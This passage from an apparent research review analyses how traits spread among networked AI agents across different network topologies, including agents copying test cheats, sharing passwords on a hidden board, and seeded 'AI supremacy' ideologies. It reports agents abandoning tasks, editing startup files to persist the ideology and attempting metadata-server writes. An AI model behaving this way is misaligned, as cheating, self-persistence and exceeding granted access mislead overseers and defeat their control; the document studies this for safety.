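Some of what the agents shared must have spread by contact, because an agent that used a password another had posted did not come up with it alone. The willingness to cheat is harder to trace. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these 22% made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that had been solved. Agents that could work for longer also took part more often. Impossible tasks and long running times may have led many agents both to look for a way to cheat and to find the board.

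Training is another possible cause. According to OpenAI, the model behind most of the activity had sometimes used improvised channels during training, which reinforced the behavior. OpenAI replaced the package store on July 6, erasing an earlier set of messages, but agents had set up new channels by July 8. A habit learned in training is stored in the model's weights, so it remains after the text that agents could copy is erased from a shared file.

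Agents on the board sometimes adopted similar practices without copying each other. One agent created a personal mailbox there on July 9, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent created one, apparently without seeing the first. The earliest clear case of copying that Wijk and colleagues found came about eight hours after that, when an agent looked at a third agent's mailbox and decided to follow the new convention.

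Wijk and colleagues studied only agents that had used the board, so they could not compare these agents with similar ones that never found it. A matched comparison would run the same model on the same tasks with and without access to the board. Some teams would also need a board but no assignments from the coordinator, to separate the coordinator's effect from the board's.

### Unequal interaction on Moltbook

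Hubs can also form in an open network without anyone planning them. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has hundreds of thousands of members, and Passaro and colleagues describe their interactions as highly hierarchical. In their simulations, this kind of hierarchy gives the best-connected agents influence over a convention far out of proportion to their number.

The hub pattern on Moltbook doesn't show who influences whom. An agent may attract replies because others adopt its ideas, or because it posts more often on subjects they already discuss. Agents built on the same model may also write similar posts without having read one another. Papadopoulos and colleagues found no convincing case of an idea that kept spreading on Moltbook, so hubs were evidently not enough to sustain one. To measure what a central position adds, researchers would have to give the same idea to well-connected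 and poorly connected agents at random and count how many others adopt it.

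## Fully connected systems: more exposure and more dissent

In a fully connected team, every agent reads every other agent, so none has the special position of a star's center. Each added link shows an agent one more peer, which may or may not have adopted the trait. A peer with the trait can help it spread, while a peer without it can hold it back, so the effect of a link depends on how many agents already have the trait.

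### One seed among fifteen

Suppose one agent in a fully connected team of 15 is a seed. Each of the other 14 agents reads the seed and 13 agents without the trait. In a ring of 15, where each agent reads only its two neighbors, the seed reaches two agents instead of 14. But it makes up half of what each of those two reads, compared with 7% in the fully connected team.

The table compares the two using the S-shaped curve that De Marzo and colleagues fitted to choices between opposing opinions. It assumes that agents have no preference of their own (*h* = 0) and follow the majority moderately (*β* = 2). It shows how many agents would adopt the trait, on average, if every agent without it answered once. In the ring, the adopters sit side by side.

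| Adopters now | Chance that each other agent adopts, fully connected | New adopters, fully connected | New adopters, ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 15% | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 50% | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 85% | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| 13 | 97% | 1.9 | 1.0 |

With one initial adopter, the fully connected team produces about a third as many new adopters as the ring. With four adopters it produces more than the ring, and with seven it converts about four agents per round. The ring stays at about one per round because only the two agents next to the group of adopters can see an adopter.

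Dissent also affects agents that have already adopted the trait. When the fully connected team has four adopters, each sees only three other adopters among its 14 peers. An adopter that isn't a fixed seed then has a 91% chance of dropping the trait at its next answer. In the ring, an adopter between two other adopters has a 2% chance of dropping it.

These figures assume that agents respond to the share of their peers with the trait. They also assume that the same curve holds for an agent with two neighbors, which nobody has measured. Dissent may do little to stop a trait like Vaid's cheat, which one teammate's code could pass on despite several honest submissions.

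### Agreement among peers and a single dissenter

When all of an agent's peers agree, adding more peers who share their view increases exposure without changing the share of peers who hold it. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested this with six current models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model first filled in the blank in a sentence 100 times to show which words it preferred. It then chose between words in a multiple-choice question, either alone or after reading that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had all picked the word it chose less often.

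When participants gave a word the model already tended to choose, one participant raised that word's share of the model's answers by 22 percentage points and ten raised it by 49, with nearly all of the increase reached by the fifth. Even ten participants had almost no effect when their word would have largely changed the sentence's meaning. The number of agreeing peers therefore matters only up to about five, and only for answers the model was already likely to give. If the same holds for other behaviors, most of the links in a fully connected team of 15 add little exposure once several peers agree.

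One dissenter may not do much to protect models from a wrong majority. In Asch's experiments with people, a single participant who gave the right answer reduced conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. *LLMs Trust Their Own* tested this with 12 open-weight models that were told which group they and their peers belonged to. When the whole majority came from the model's own group, the model followed it to a wrong answer 16.7% of the time. Adding a correct peer from the same group lowered this only to 16.4%, and adding one from the other group raised it to 21.4%.

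In Chataigner and colleagues' star, by contrast, one normal response out of four protected the center. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the center had already made its own decision and one dissenter out of four is a larger share than one against seven.

### Agreement in groups of up to 1,000

De Marzo and colleagues tested whether large groups of agents agree without being told to, in a paper first released in 2024 and published in *Science Advances* in 2026. Half of the agents started with one meaningless option and half with another. The software then picked one agent at a time, showed it everyone else's current choice and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier choices and no reward for agreeing.

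In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in none. Two thresholds for *β* explain the difference.

1. If the group has a small lead *m* for one option, the adoption curve turns it into a lead of about *βm* once everyone has answered. The lead grows only if *β* is above 1.
2. Even in a group that fully agrees, each agent has a chance of about e^(−2*β*) of choosing the other option at its next answer. With *N* agents, the expected number of such lapses is *N*e^(−2*β*), which is below one only if *β* is above ½ ln *N*.

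The second threshold is 1.35 for 15 agents, 1.96 for 50 and 3.45 for 1,000. It rises with group size, while the measured *β* of most models fell. The two met at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's *β* was still above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. Above the size where the two meet, a group can agree only by a very rare coincidence, and the expected time to agreement grows exponentially with group size.

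These limits apply to how a group settles an even split, not to how it resists a rare trait. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) repeated the analysis and found that models recognize a 75% majority perfectly at every group size, and that only slim majorities become harder to follow as groups grow. A large group may therefore fail to settle a nearly even split but still strongly resist a single seed.

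The same tendency helps a trait persist once most agents have it. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* gives the example of coding agents that keep choosing an inefficient function because it is already common in the codebase. In that case, the dissenting agents are the ones that would write a better function.

### Group size when agents meet in pairs

Larger groups gave more predictable results in a study where agents saw only one partner at a time. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) ran the naming game with the same four models and five-interaction memory as Passaro and colleagues, and let any agent meet any other.

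Flint and colleagues compared each model's preference before any interaction with the word its group finally agreed on. Across 11 pairs of words and groups of 24 agents, interaction changed the preference in three ways:

- **Amplified.** Llama agents leaned toward "Mexican" over "American", and their groups chose it more often than single agents did.
- **Created.** GPT-4o agents had no preference between "White" and "African", but their groups favored "African".
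- **Reversed.** Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but their groups settled on "gay".

The direction also depended on the model. Groups running QwQ and Phi-4 agreed on "her" and those running GPT-4o and Llama agreed on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same preference.

For the pair "White" and "African", GPT-4o groups chose "African" 59.9% of the time with three agents, 72.0% with ten, 98.1% with 100 and always with 1,000. In small groups, chance variation in the first choices often decides the outcome. If every first choice were a coin flip, the share choosing one word would typically differ from 50% by about 16 percentage points among ten agents, but by only 1.6 among 1,000. Because chance matters less in large groups, the models' systematic responses to their memories determine the result.

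The change is abrupt, and the group size at which it happens varies from case to case. Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents, for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for QwQ choosing between "Black" and "White". For two of the pairs, large Llama groups never settled on one word. A test with a few agents can therefore miss a bias or get its direction wrong.

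These groups had no seeds, so the experiment shows which convention arises by itself. It also separates two effects of group size. In the *Science Advances* study, each agent in a larger group had to judge a longer list of peers. In this experiment, an agent's view of its peers stayed the same as the group grew, and the larger size only averaged out random variation.

### A minority in a lattice and in a fully connected group

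Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared how a 20% minority fared in ten networks, each with 100 agents running Gemini 1.5 Flash. One network was fully connected, and another was a lattice, in which agents read only their immediate neighbors. The agents answered whether they felt positive about green energy because of its financial benefits.

When the minority said no, the fully connected group never reached agreement in ten runs, while the lattice always did, after an average of 4.8 rounds. All ten networks reached agreement in every run when the minority said yes, in about four to five rounds.

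The single-agent thresholds for this question explain most of the pattern. An agent that had said no usually changed its answer only when about 95% of its peers disagreed, while one that had said yes usually changed at 55%. In the fully connected group, every agent in a "no" minority sees about 81% disagreement, which isn't enough to change its answer. In a sparser network, some see much more. If each agent has 19 neighbors, as in most of the networks tested, a member of the minority has an 8% chance that at least 18 of them disagree with it. It may then switch, which leaves its former allies more isolated.

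When the minority says yes, links make little difference because 81% disagreement is far above the 55% needed. Full connection gives everyone almost the same view, which can keep a stubborn minority from either spreading or disappearing.

Full connection can reduce disagreement much faster than a ring when agents move toward their neighbors' average instead of waiting for a threshold. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) had 20 agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash discuss topics such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. Disagreement halved at close to the rate predicted by a standard averaging model. If each agent gives 70% of the weight to its own opinion and divides the rest equally among its neighbors, the model predicts that disagreement will halve in 1.8 rounds in a fully connected group and 47 in a ring.

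The averaging model correctly predicted whether the agents' final opinion would be for, neutral or against only 32% of the time, no better than guessing. Groups that started mostly in favor of Bitcoin could still turn against it, and groups that started mostly against veganism could turn in favor. The agents therefore moved toward an opinion the language model already leaned to, whatever the initial majority. In such a group, a trait that fits this lean could seem to spread by contagion even if the seed had little effect.

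### Enough neighbors for accuracy, few enough for containment

Reading more peers also helps an agent correct its own mistakes. Niu and colleagues calculate how many peers an agent must read to do this, and compare that number with the most it can read before an error multiplies.

On the accuracy side, an agent has one signal of its own and one from each of its *d* neighbors. Each signal is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the agent follows the majority. With two neighbors, the majority is right if all three signals are right or exactly two are, which has probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.65, that is 71.8%. Going from 2*r* − 1 signals to 2*r* + 1 adds

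(*p* − ½) × C(2*r*, *r*) × [*p*(1 − *p*)]ʳ,

where C(2*r*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* of 2*r* signals. The gain is always positive if *p* is above ½, but it shrinks as signals accumulate.

| Neighbors | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 16 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 65.0% | 71.8% | 76.5% | 82.8% | 88.7% | 90.1% | 95.8% |

A target of 90% therefore requires at least 16 neighbors. Each agent has 14 neighbors in a fully connected team of 15, slightly too few, and 31 in a fully connected team of 32, which is more than enough.

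The reproduction number is *R* = *qτλ*, where *q* is the chance that an exposure converts an agent and *τ* is the number of exposures per link. In a network where every agent has *k* neighbors, the eigenvalue *λ* is *k*. Containment requires *R* below 1, so each agent must have fewer than 1/(*qτ*) neighbors. Niu and colleagues set *τ* to 0.12 and tried three values of *q*.

| *q* | Most neighbors with *R* below 1, 32 agents | Neighbors per agent that meet both demands |
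|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 31 (all the others) | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | 24 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 12 | None |

At *q* = 2/3, an agent with 12 neighbors is right only 87% of the time, and with 16 neighbors *R* is 1.28. Arranging the links unevenly can't help. If every agent has at least 16 neighbors, the average is at least 16, and *λ* is never below the average. In general, no network meets both requirements if *qτ* times the required number of neighbors is 1 or more. If senders divide a fixed amount of communication among their recipients, extra links don't raise *R* and the conflict disappears.

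One half of the calculation assumes agents that follow the majority of 17 signals, and the other assumes agents that adopt an error after a single exposure. An agent can't do both on the same matter, so the trade-off applies to teams that vote on some matters, such as the answer to a question, but copy others from a single example, such as a way to pass a test.

### Errors that copies share

The accuracy calculation also assumes that agents make mistakes independently, which is doubtful for copies of one model. Suppose that all the copies give the same answer on a share *c* of tasks, with 65% accuracy, and judge the remaining tasks independently. More neighbors then help only on the remaining tasks. Overall accuracy is 0.65*c* + (1 − *c*)*B*, where *B* is the accuracy of a majority of independent signals.

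| Share of tasks with identical answers (*c*) | Neighbors needed for 90% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 22 |
| 0.2 | 34 |
| 0.3 | No number is enough |

With *c* = 0.2, even a fully connected team of 32 misses the target, because it is right only 89.6% of the time. With *c* = 0.3, accuracy can't exceed 89.5% in a team of any size. In the case with *q* = 1/3, the acceptable range shrinks from 16–24 neighbors to 22–24 at *c* = 0.1, and at *c* = 0.2 no number of neighbors is acceptable. The added links carry errors as before but bring less independent evidence.

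Discussion can have a similar effect on agents that start out independent. Once they have read one another's messages, their answers partly repeat those messages, so a vote among 15 agents may reflect only a few independent judgments. Voting on the answers they gave before the discussion avoids this problem, but it doesn't remove errors that copies share from the start.

### When dissent holds and when it gives way

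Full connection contains a trait best when agents form their first answers independently, few of them are seeds, and a majority vote follows soon afterward. In the majority-following team of 15 with one seed, if each of the other agents answers once after reading everyone's answers, the chance that at least seven adopt the trait and change the result of the vote is less than one in ten million.

This protection can fail if a single exposure is convincing enough. Suppose that seeing one cheat among 14 teammates' submissions led an agent to cheat 49% of the time, the rate estimated for gpt-5.6-terra from Vaid's data. There would then be a 58% chance that most agents were cheating after one round.

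A seed that never changes can also succeed, given enough time. A few agents occasionally choose the trait at about the same time by chance, and a permanent seed reduces the number needed to start a shift. The next table uses the same adoption curve for a fully connected team of 15, with agents answering one at a time and without memory. Each ordinary agent answers once per round on average.

| Permanent seeds | Average rounds until 8 of 15 agents have the trait |
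|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 |
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 |

After a ten-round test with one permanent seed, most agents would usually still lack the trait, but it would probably take over if the team kept running. Similarly, in the experiments with planted errors, fully connected teams mostly resisted a bias planted once but were less resistant to an attacker that kept arguing.

A seed can also make itself look like several agents by posting more. If it posts five messages while the other 13 peers post one each, it accounts for 28% of the messages an agent reads. An agent that counts messages instead of senders would then have a 14% chance of adopting the behavior, instead of 3%.

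Once a trait has a majority, removing the seeds may not undo the change. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that always supported "biological sex classification" to a fully connected group of 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B. Without added agents, such groups always moved from an even split to "gender self-identification". The added agents switched the group to their opinion, and it kept that opinion after they were removed. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 added agents had only a temporary effect, because the model's preference was too strong.

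Whether a group can get stuck on an opinion its members disfavor depends on the strength of that preference (*h*) and on how strongly agents follow the majority (*β*). At *β* = 2, this can happen when *h* is below about 0.27. More than 60% of the opinion pairs met the corresponding condition for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 30% for GPT-5 mini. In some of these cases, temporary agents equal to less than 10% of the group were enough to change the group's opinion.

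## Hierarchies and separated teams

In a fully connected team of 15, every agent reads the output of the other 14. In a hierarchy of the same size, a worker may read only its manager's output, and teams may be connected only through the managers above them. A trait can move down from a manager to its workers, up from a worker to its manager, or sideways between agents in the same layer.

### Down, up and sideways

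A trait usually spreads down a hierarchy more easily than up, just as it spreads more easily from the center of a star network than from its edge. A worker reads only its manager's messages and usually has instructions to obey them, while a manager can compare reports from several workers.

To see how much this asymmetry matters, consider a tree of 15 agents in layers of one, two, four and eight. Suppose a manager passes a trait to each direct subordinate with probability 0.8, and a subordinate passes it to its manager with probability 0.2. An adopter just above the bottom layer converts 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 workers on average, so its branch has 2.6 adopters, including itself. One layer higher, the branch has 1 + 1.6 × 2.6 = 5.2 adopters, and a seed at the top leads to 1 + 1.6 × 5.2 = 9.3. A seed in the bottom layer has no subordinates and only a 0.2 probability of converting its manager, so it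 leads to 1.5 adopters on average.

The table repeats the calculation for 15 agents in fewer layers.

| Agents per layer, from the top | Expected adopters, seed at the top | Expected adopters, seed at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 14 | 12.2 | 3.3 |
| 1, 2, 12 | 10.3 | 2.2 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 9.3 | 1.5 |

Going from two layers to four reduces a seed's reach by about a quarter if it starts at the top and by about half if it starts at the bottom. Moving the seed from the bottom to the top multiplies its reach by four to six. The layer where a trait starts therefore matters more than the number of layers, but only because the probability of spreading differs between the two directions. If it were 0.5 in both, moving the seed to the top would multiply its reach by about 1.6, while going from four layers to two would roughly double it.

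A trait is unlikely to spread between separate teams through the hierarchy. Two workers in different halves of the four-layer tree are six steps apart, three up and three down, so a trait gets from one to the other with probability 0.2³ × 0.8³, or 0.4%. Even a weak direct link between teams can undo most of this separation. If both workers could also read a shared folder that passed on the trait only 5% of the time, the trait would be about 12 times as likely to spread through the folder as through the hierarchy.

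### What a manager can learn by comparing reports

Anthropic tested a task much like a manager's. A listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based only on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the listener that a source might be unreliable. The scouts' reports partly overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. As the rate of lying increased, accuracy on the routing task fell to 0.62 for the Claude Sonnet models but stayed near 0.85 for Claude Mythos 5.

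Comparing workers' reports protects a manager only where the reports overlap, and it helps less when all the workers run the same model. In another Anthropic experiment, more than half of the agents in a swarm chose to build one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could communicate, so a manager comparing their reports would have found that they agreed.

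Distrusting a report because it disagrees with the others can also mean rejecting a correct one. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, and divided the facts so that the evidence they all shared favored the wrong one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose the right option about 85% of the time, and groups running other models did so 17–36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. These groups had no manager, but a manager that sides with most of its workers could miss a correction in the same way.

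Some traits can also spread without leaving anything in a report that a manager could question. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) biased one of six agents toward a concept by adding text unrelated in meaning to that concept. The bias weakened as it spread but persisted through the whole network.

### One gateway into a coding team

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested what happens when an ideology can enter a team through only one agent. Six coding agents, including the seed, had 30 turns each. The seed could only send private messages, while the other five took tasks from a common queue and worked on shared files. The seed could message all five in the fully connected version, but only one in the "separate" version, and that agent could communicate with the other four.

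Adoption was low in the separate version because the ideology usually did not spread past the intermediary. The extra step alone would not necessarily lower adoption much. If every agent with the ideology had a 60% chance of converting each agent it contacted, a seed with direct access would convert 60% of the others on average. A seed that had to go through an intermediary would convert 41%, because it would convert the intermediary 60% of the time and each agent beyond the intermediary 36% of the time. But if the intermediary had only a 10% chance of converting each agent, the average would drop to 17%. The intermediary was plausibly a weaker spreader than the seed, because it had coding work to do and the seed's only job was to spread the ideology.

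The researchers also chose the seeds in a way that favored direct access. A language model rewrote the seeds' instructions over about nine generations, and the researchers kept the versions that spread best in fully connected trials. They did not select those seeds for their ability to get past an intermediary. When they later selected ideologies on two-hop chains, some spread over ten hops with their content mostly intact. A gateway might therefore offer less protection against an attacker who prepares for it.

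The effect of the ideologies in the fully connected version depended strongly on the model. The "AI supremacy" ideology spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. In the case the researchers describe in detail, Gemini agents abandoned their tasks and edited a startup file so that the ideology would persist. One agent also tried to write to the cloud provider's metadata server, which happened in only one of 20 trials. When the ideology was harmless, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents started a whale translation project instead of doing their assigned work.

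Agents that had adopted a harmful ideology often discussed how to convert or "purge" the others. One told a teammate to ignore or overwrite any message from an agent that had not acknowledged the new mandate. Workers can pressure one another this way only if they have direct links to each other.

The separate version tests a gateway, such as the one agent in a company that reads outside email, rather than a full hierarchy. The intermediary had no authority over the other four, which did the same kind of work and could message one another. It also received no reports from them to compare with the seed's messages before deciding what to believe. If the intermediary were their manager, it might adopt the ideology less often but spread it further when it did.

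### When seeing more helps and when it hurts

Ilami and Heydari (2026) studied contagion between agents that exchanged no messages in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*. Ten agents running Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, played six games of 20 rounds each. By default, an agent saw its own history and an anonymous summary of the group's last result. A link to another agent also revealed that agent's past actions, but not its payoffs or current choice. The researchers set the links after the first round and ran each condition 12 times. Of the 1,080 episodes, 504 varied the number of links, 288 varied their arrangement, and 288 varied when agents could use them.

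In three of the games, copying others broadly helps the group. In the other three, each agent has a reason to do something that hurts the group if many do it. The scores add up the agents' results over all rounds, with later rounds counting for less.

| Game | Choice | Score with no links | Score with all 90 links | Rank correlation of score with number of links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Take a safe reward or pay to try an unknown one | 1,823 | 2,031 | +0.89 |
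| Sum guessing | Pick a number so that all ten add up to a hidden target | −8,640 | −5,665 | +0.35 |
| Stag hunt | Take a safe reward or join a hunt that needs all ten | 2,082 | 2,408 | +0.06 |
| Public goods | Give tokens to a shared pool or keep them | 9,299 | 5,514 | −0.60 |
| Threshold public goods | The same, but the pool pays only after gifts pass a threshold | 3,628 | 2,793 | −0.24 |
| Crowded bar | Stay home or go to a bar that is pleasant only if fewer than 70% go | 192 | 125 | −0.54 |

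In the public goods game, agents that could see everyone gave less than half as much as agents that could see nobody. They gave an average of about 6 of their 20 tokens per round, compared with about 13. These averages can be calculated from the groups' scores of 5,514 and 9,299. Each token given costs the giver half a token but earns the group four more, so if the ten agents give *C* tokens in total, the group earns 200 + 4*C* in that round. The discounted weights of the 20 rounds add up to 12.83, so dividing a score by 12.83 gives the group's average earnings per round.

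Imitation was strong enough to explain this. Ilami and Heydari estimated how each agent's next move depended on the average action of the agents it observed, controlling for its own previous action and the actions of agents it could not see. In the public goods game, an agent gave 0.38 tokens more for each additional token its observed peers had given on average. In the bar game, agents tended to do the opposite of what they had seen, which can still hurt the group if many see a full bar and all stay home the next night. They reacted even more strongly to the agents they could not see, probably because every agent was told the total attendance.

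The split between the two kinds of game is less certain than the table may suggest. The number of links never correlated negatively with the score in the first three games and always did in the other three, but with only six games, even a perfect split would arise by chance 5% of the time. The correlation for the stag hunt was not significant. In the threshold game, the score fell to 3,057 with 40 links, rose to 3,572 with 70, and fell again with 90. Ilami and Heydari suggest that links spread both free-riding and the joint effort needed to reach the threshold. They also caution that other models may behave differently.

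### Two groups and a bridge

Ilami and Heydari then compared four arrangements, each with 40 links, so agents observed four others on average. One had hubs, one gave every agent the same number of links, one mixed the whole group well, and one, a "barbell", joined two tight groups with a single bridge. The arrangement made little difference in the first three games. In the other three, the barbell scored lowest and the network with hubs scored highest.

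| Game | Hubs | Equal links | Well mixed | Two groups and a bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 8,870 | 8,761 | 8,032 | 6,189 |
| Threshold public goods | 3,567 | 3,135 | 3,425 | 3,110 |
| Crowded bar | 163 | 124 | 151 | 110 |

The barbell scored 13–33% below the best arrangement in each game. It was clearly worse than every other arrangement only in the public goods game, where agents gave about 7 tokens in the barbell and 12 in the network with hubs. In the threshold game it scored 25 points below the network with equal links, and each score had a standard error of about 130. The network with 40 randomly placed links did no better in the earlier experiment, at 3,057, so separation can't be the only cause of poor results in the threshold game.

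Ilami and Heydari attribute the barbell's result to local entrenchment, in which a harmful behavior settles in each group and the bridge carries too little outside influence to correct it. In their averaging model, influence crosses the bridge slowly. If agents give half their weight to the peers they observe, and the shared feedback has no effect, a difference between the two groups takes about 19 rounds to halve, which is almost the whole game. In the well-mixed network, differences halve in about three rounds.

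Slow mixing can't be the whole explanation, because averaging brings groups together without lowering their overall level much. Something must also pull behavior downward, such as agents copying low contributions more readily than high ones. The members of a tight group also observe nearly the same people, so they may all react to the same bad example at once. The two groups in this experiment were never fully separate, because everyone contributed to the same pool and saw the same total.

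Separating agents into teams can stop a behavior from spreading between teams but help it spread within one. Suppose two teams of five are fully connected inside, with one link between them, and an agent adopts a behavior once at least half of its contacts have. If two agents in the same team adopt it, they make up half of most teammates' contacts, so the whole team soon adopts it. The linked agent in the other team then has only one adopter among its five contacts and does not adopt. If all ten agents were fully connected, the two initial adopters would be only two of every other agent's nine contacts, so the behavior would stay with those two instead of reaching five.

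If one exposure can be enough to pass on the behavior, this advantage of full connection disappears, and the bridge delays or prevents the spread. Separation also can't contain a behavior that starts in both teams. Ilami and Heydari did not seed the behavior, and agents running the same model with the same incentives could drift toward free-riding in either group.

An entrenched team is a particular problem in a hierarchy because its workers may all share a bias, which the manager then can't detect by comparing their reports. In Chataigner and colleagues' star network, the central agent's decisions changed only when all four edge agents carried the bias. If workers talk among themselves before they report, a single biased worker could spread the bias to all of them.

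### Direct tests of hierarchies

The best-known result in favor of hierarchies comes from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old models. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent faulty in each of six existing systems. They either rewrote the agent's profile so that it made hidden mistakes or inserted errors into its messages. The tasks were coding, math, translation and text evaluation. Average performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, 10.5% in flat ones and 23.7% in linear ones. The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for the hierarchical systems, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods, but still ranks them as the most resilient.

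These hierarchies had only three or four agents. In one, two debaters answered the same question and a judge decided between them. The faulty agent was always a debater or a solver, never the judge or critic above it. The test therefore covers upward spread under favorable conditions, with a small team and overlapping reports, but not faults that start at the top. Each structure was also represented by just two systems, which differed in roles and prompts as well as links.

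Huang and colleagues compared layers in two of the other systems. In Camel, where one agent gives instructions and another carries them out, accuracy on coding problems was 25.3% with a faulty instructor and 29.3% with a faulty assistant. In MetaGPT, it was 22.0% with a faulty product manager and 26.8% with a faulty engineer. Both results are consistent with faults doing more damage higher in the hierarchy. They also note that Camel's assistant had trouble recognizing bad instructions because its role was to follow them. But with 164 problems, each gap is only seven or eight problems and could be due to chance.

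A manager's check can also fail when a report sounds reassuring. Huang and colleagues found an example in which agents in all six systems accepted faulty code because the bug was marked as fixed in a comment. Without the comment, the agents detected the error.

Lost performance and adoption are different outcomes. A faulty engineer agent's code can ruin the result even if no other agent picks up its habits, and a team can adopt a trait that doesn't affect its test scores. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, inserted errors sometimes even helped, raising performance on text evaluation by up to 12.1% in the two-debater system with GPT-3.5. One reason is that an obvious error can prompt another agent to ask for a correction, which also fixes existing mistakes.

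Kim and colleagues tested newer models, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 260 combinations of model, architecture and benchmark. Their "centralized" system is a star, in which workers connect only to a central agent, and their "hybrid" system adds links between workers. They estimated how much extra work coordination failures caused compared with a single agent.

| Architecture | Error amplification |
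|---|---|
| Centralized | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 |
| Decentralized | 7.8 |
| Independent | 17.2 |

The independent agents had by far the highest error amplification, but contagion can't be the cause because they never read one another's work. The order of the values therefore doesn't show that a manager contains contagion or that sideways links weaken the protection. Failure rates also differed much less than error amplification did. Independent systems failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, a ratio of 1.2. Once Kim and colleagues controlled for other measures of coordination, error amplification had no significant relation to performance.

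The centralized system's performance depended mostly on the task. It scored 81% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, where workers could research separate questions in parallel, and 50% lower on a planning game in which each step depended on the one before. The experiments used only one layer of workers and at most four agents, so they can't show what additional layers of managers would do.

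Anthropic tried a larger hierarchy, with swarms of up to 80 agents that spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. One version of the instructions named a chief executive and told all the other agents to take assignments from it. Another told the agents which types of team to form, such as programmers or play testers, and a third just told them to form teams and work together. The games were poor in all three versions, and the instructions made little difference.

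Anthropic did not measure the spread of any trait. The chief executive controlled who assigned the work but not who could read it, since every agent had access to the same forum and code repository. The typical agent running Claude Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview worked mostly on files it had written itself, while agents running Sonnet 5 worked on one another's code much more. Agents in two swarms with the same chief executive could therefore see very different amounts of their coworkers' code.

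## Memory, warnings and review: what keeps a trait going and what stops it

An architecture determines which agents see a trait, but two systems with the same links can still have very different outcomes. The trait may survive in the agents' current answers, context windows or files after the original seed is gone. Warnings and review can also change how readily agents adopt it.

### Removing the seeds

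Banerjee and Moghaddas tested whether a belief outlasts the agents that introduced it. In their 30-agent network with a few hubs, they made some agents permanent believers in a weather claim, raising the share of these agents in steps from zero to 40% and then lowering it back to zero. The other agents could gain or lose the belief. An agent that held it read how many of its ten peers still accepted the claim and how many had dropped it, then answered MAINTAIN or ABANDON.

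Once every agent held the belief, they all kept it, even after the last permanent believer was gone. This is hysteresis, in which a system's state depends on its history as well as its present conditions. An agent has little reason to differ from its peers, whether they believe the claim or are undecided, so the network can stay in either state. The result held for two small models and claims about commute times.

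Banerjee and Moghaddas's measure doesn't support their conclusion that a consensus is far harder to remove than to establish. They calculated the area between the rising and falling paths, which was 0.067 for a claim of 22°C and 0.252 for 45°C. Since the falling path stayed at full belief, the area depends only on the rising one. If each takeover was a sudden jump, it happened at about 7% permanent believers for 22°C and 25–30% for 45°C. The less plausible claim was therefore harder to establish. How hard it was to remove is unknown, because the experiment only withdrew support and never added agents that argued against the claim.

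Adding opponents of a trait can have a much larger effect than removing its supporters. Suppose 50 agents all see one another, follow the majority according to De Marzo and colleagues' formula (*β* = 2) and lean slightly against a trait (a bias of 0.2). If chance is ignored, about 20 permanent adopters are enough for the trait to take over. After they leave, about 94% of the agents still hold it, but three permanent dissenters can then overturn it. If the agents lean toward the trait by the same amount, three permanent adopters can establish it, and removing it takes about 20 permanent dissenters.

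De Marzo and colleagues used temporary agents to change the opinion of a group whose ordinary agents had no memory. The new opinion lasted only because each agent kept reading the others, and an agent on its own still behaved as it had before. Testing agents individually would therefore reveal nothing wrong. Restarting them one at a time would probably achieve little, because each would read the same majority again.

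### What a restart clears

A restart should help more when an agent's own context carries the trait. Vaid gave agents two programming problems in one conversation, and the record of teammates' work was empty for the second. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record was also empty. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the gap was 7 percentage points (39% against 32%), about 1.3 standard errors.

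The conversation usually contained the agent's own cheat as well as the teammate's, so either could have caused the carry-over. In another experiment, all 84 agents copied an accepted cheat when it was labelled in the record as a teammate's, and 72 of 84 copied it when it was labelled as their own earlier attempt.

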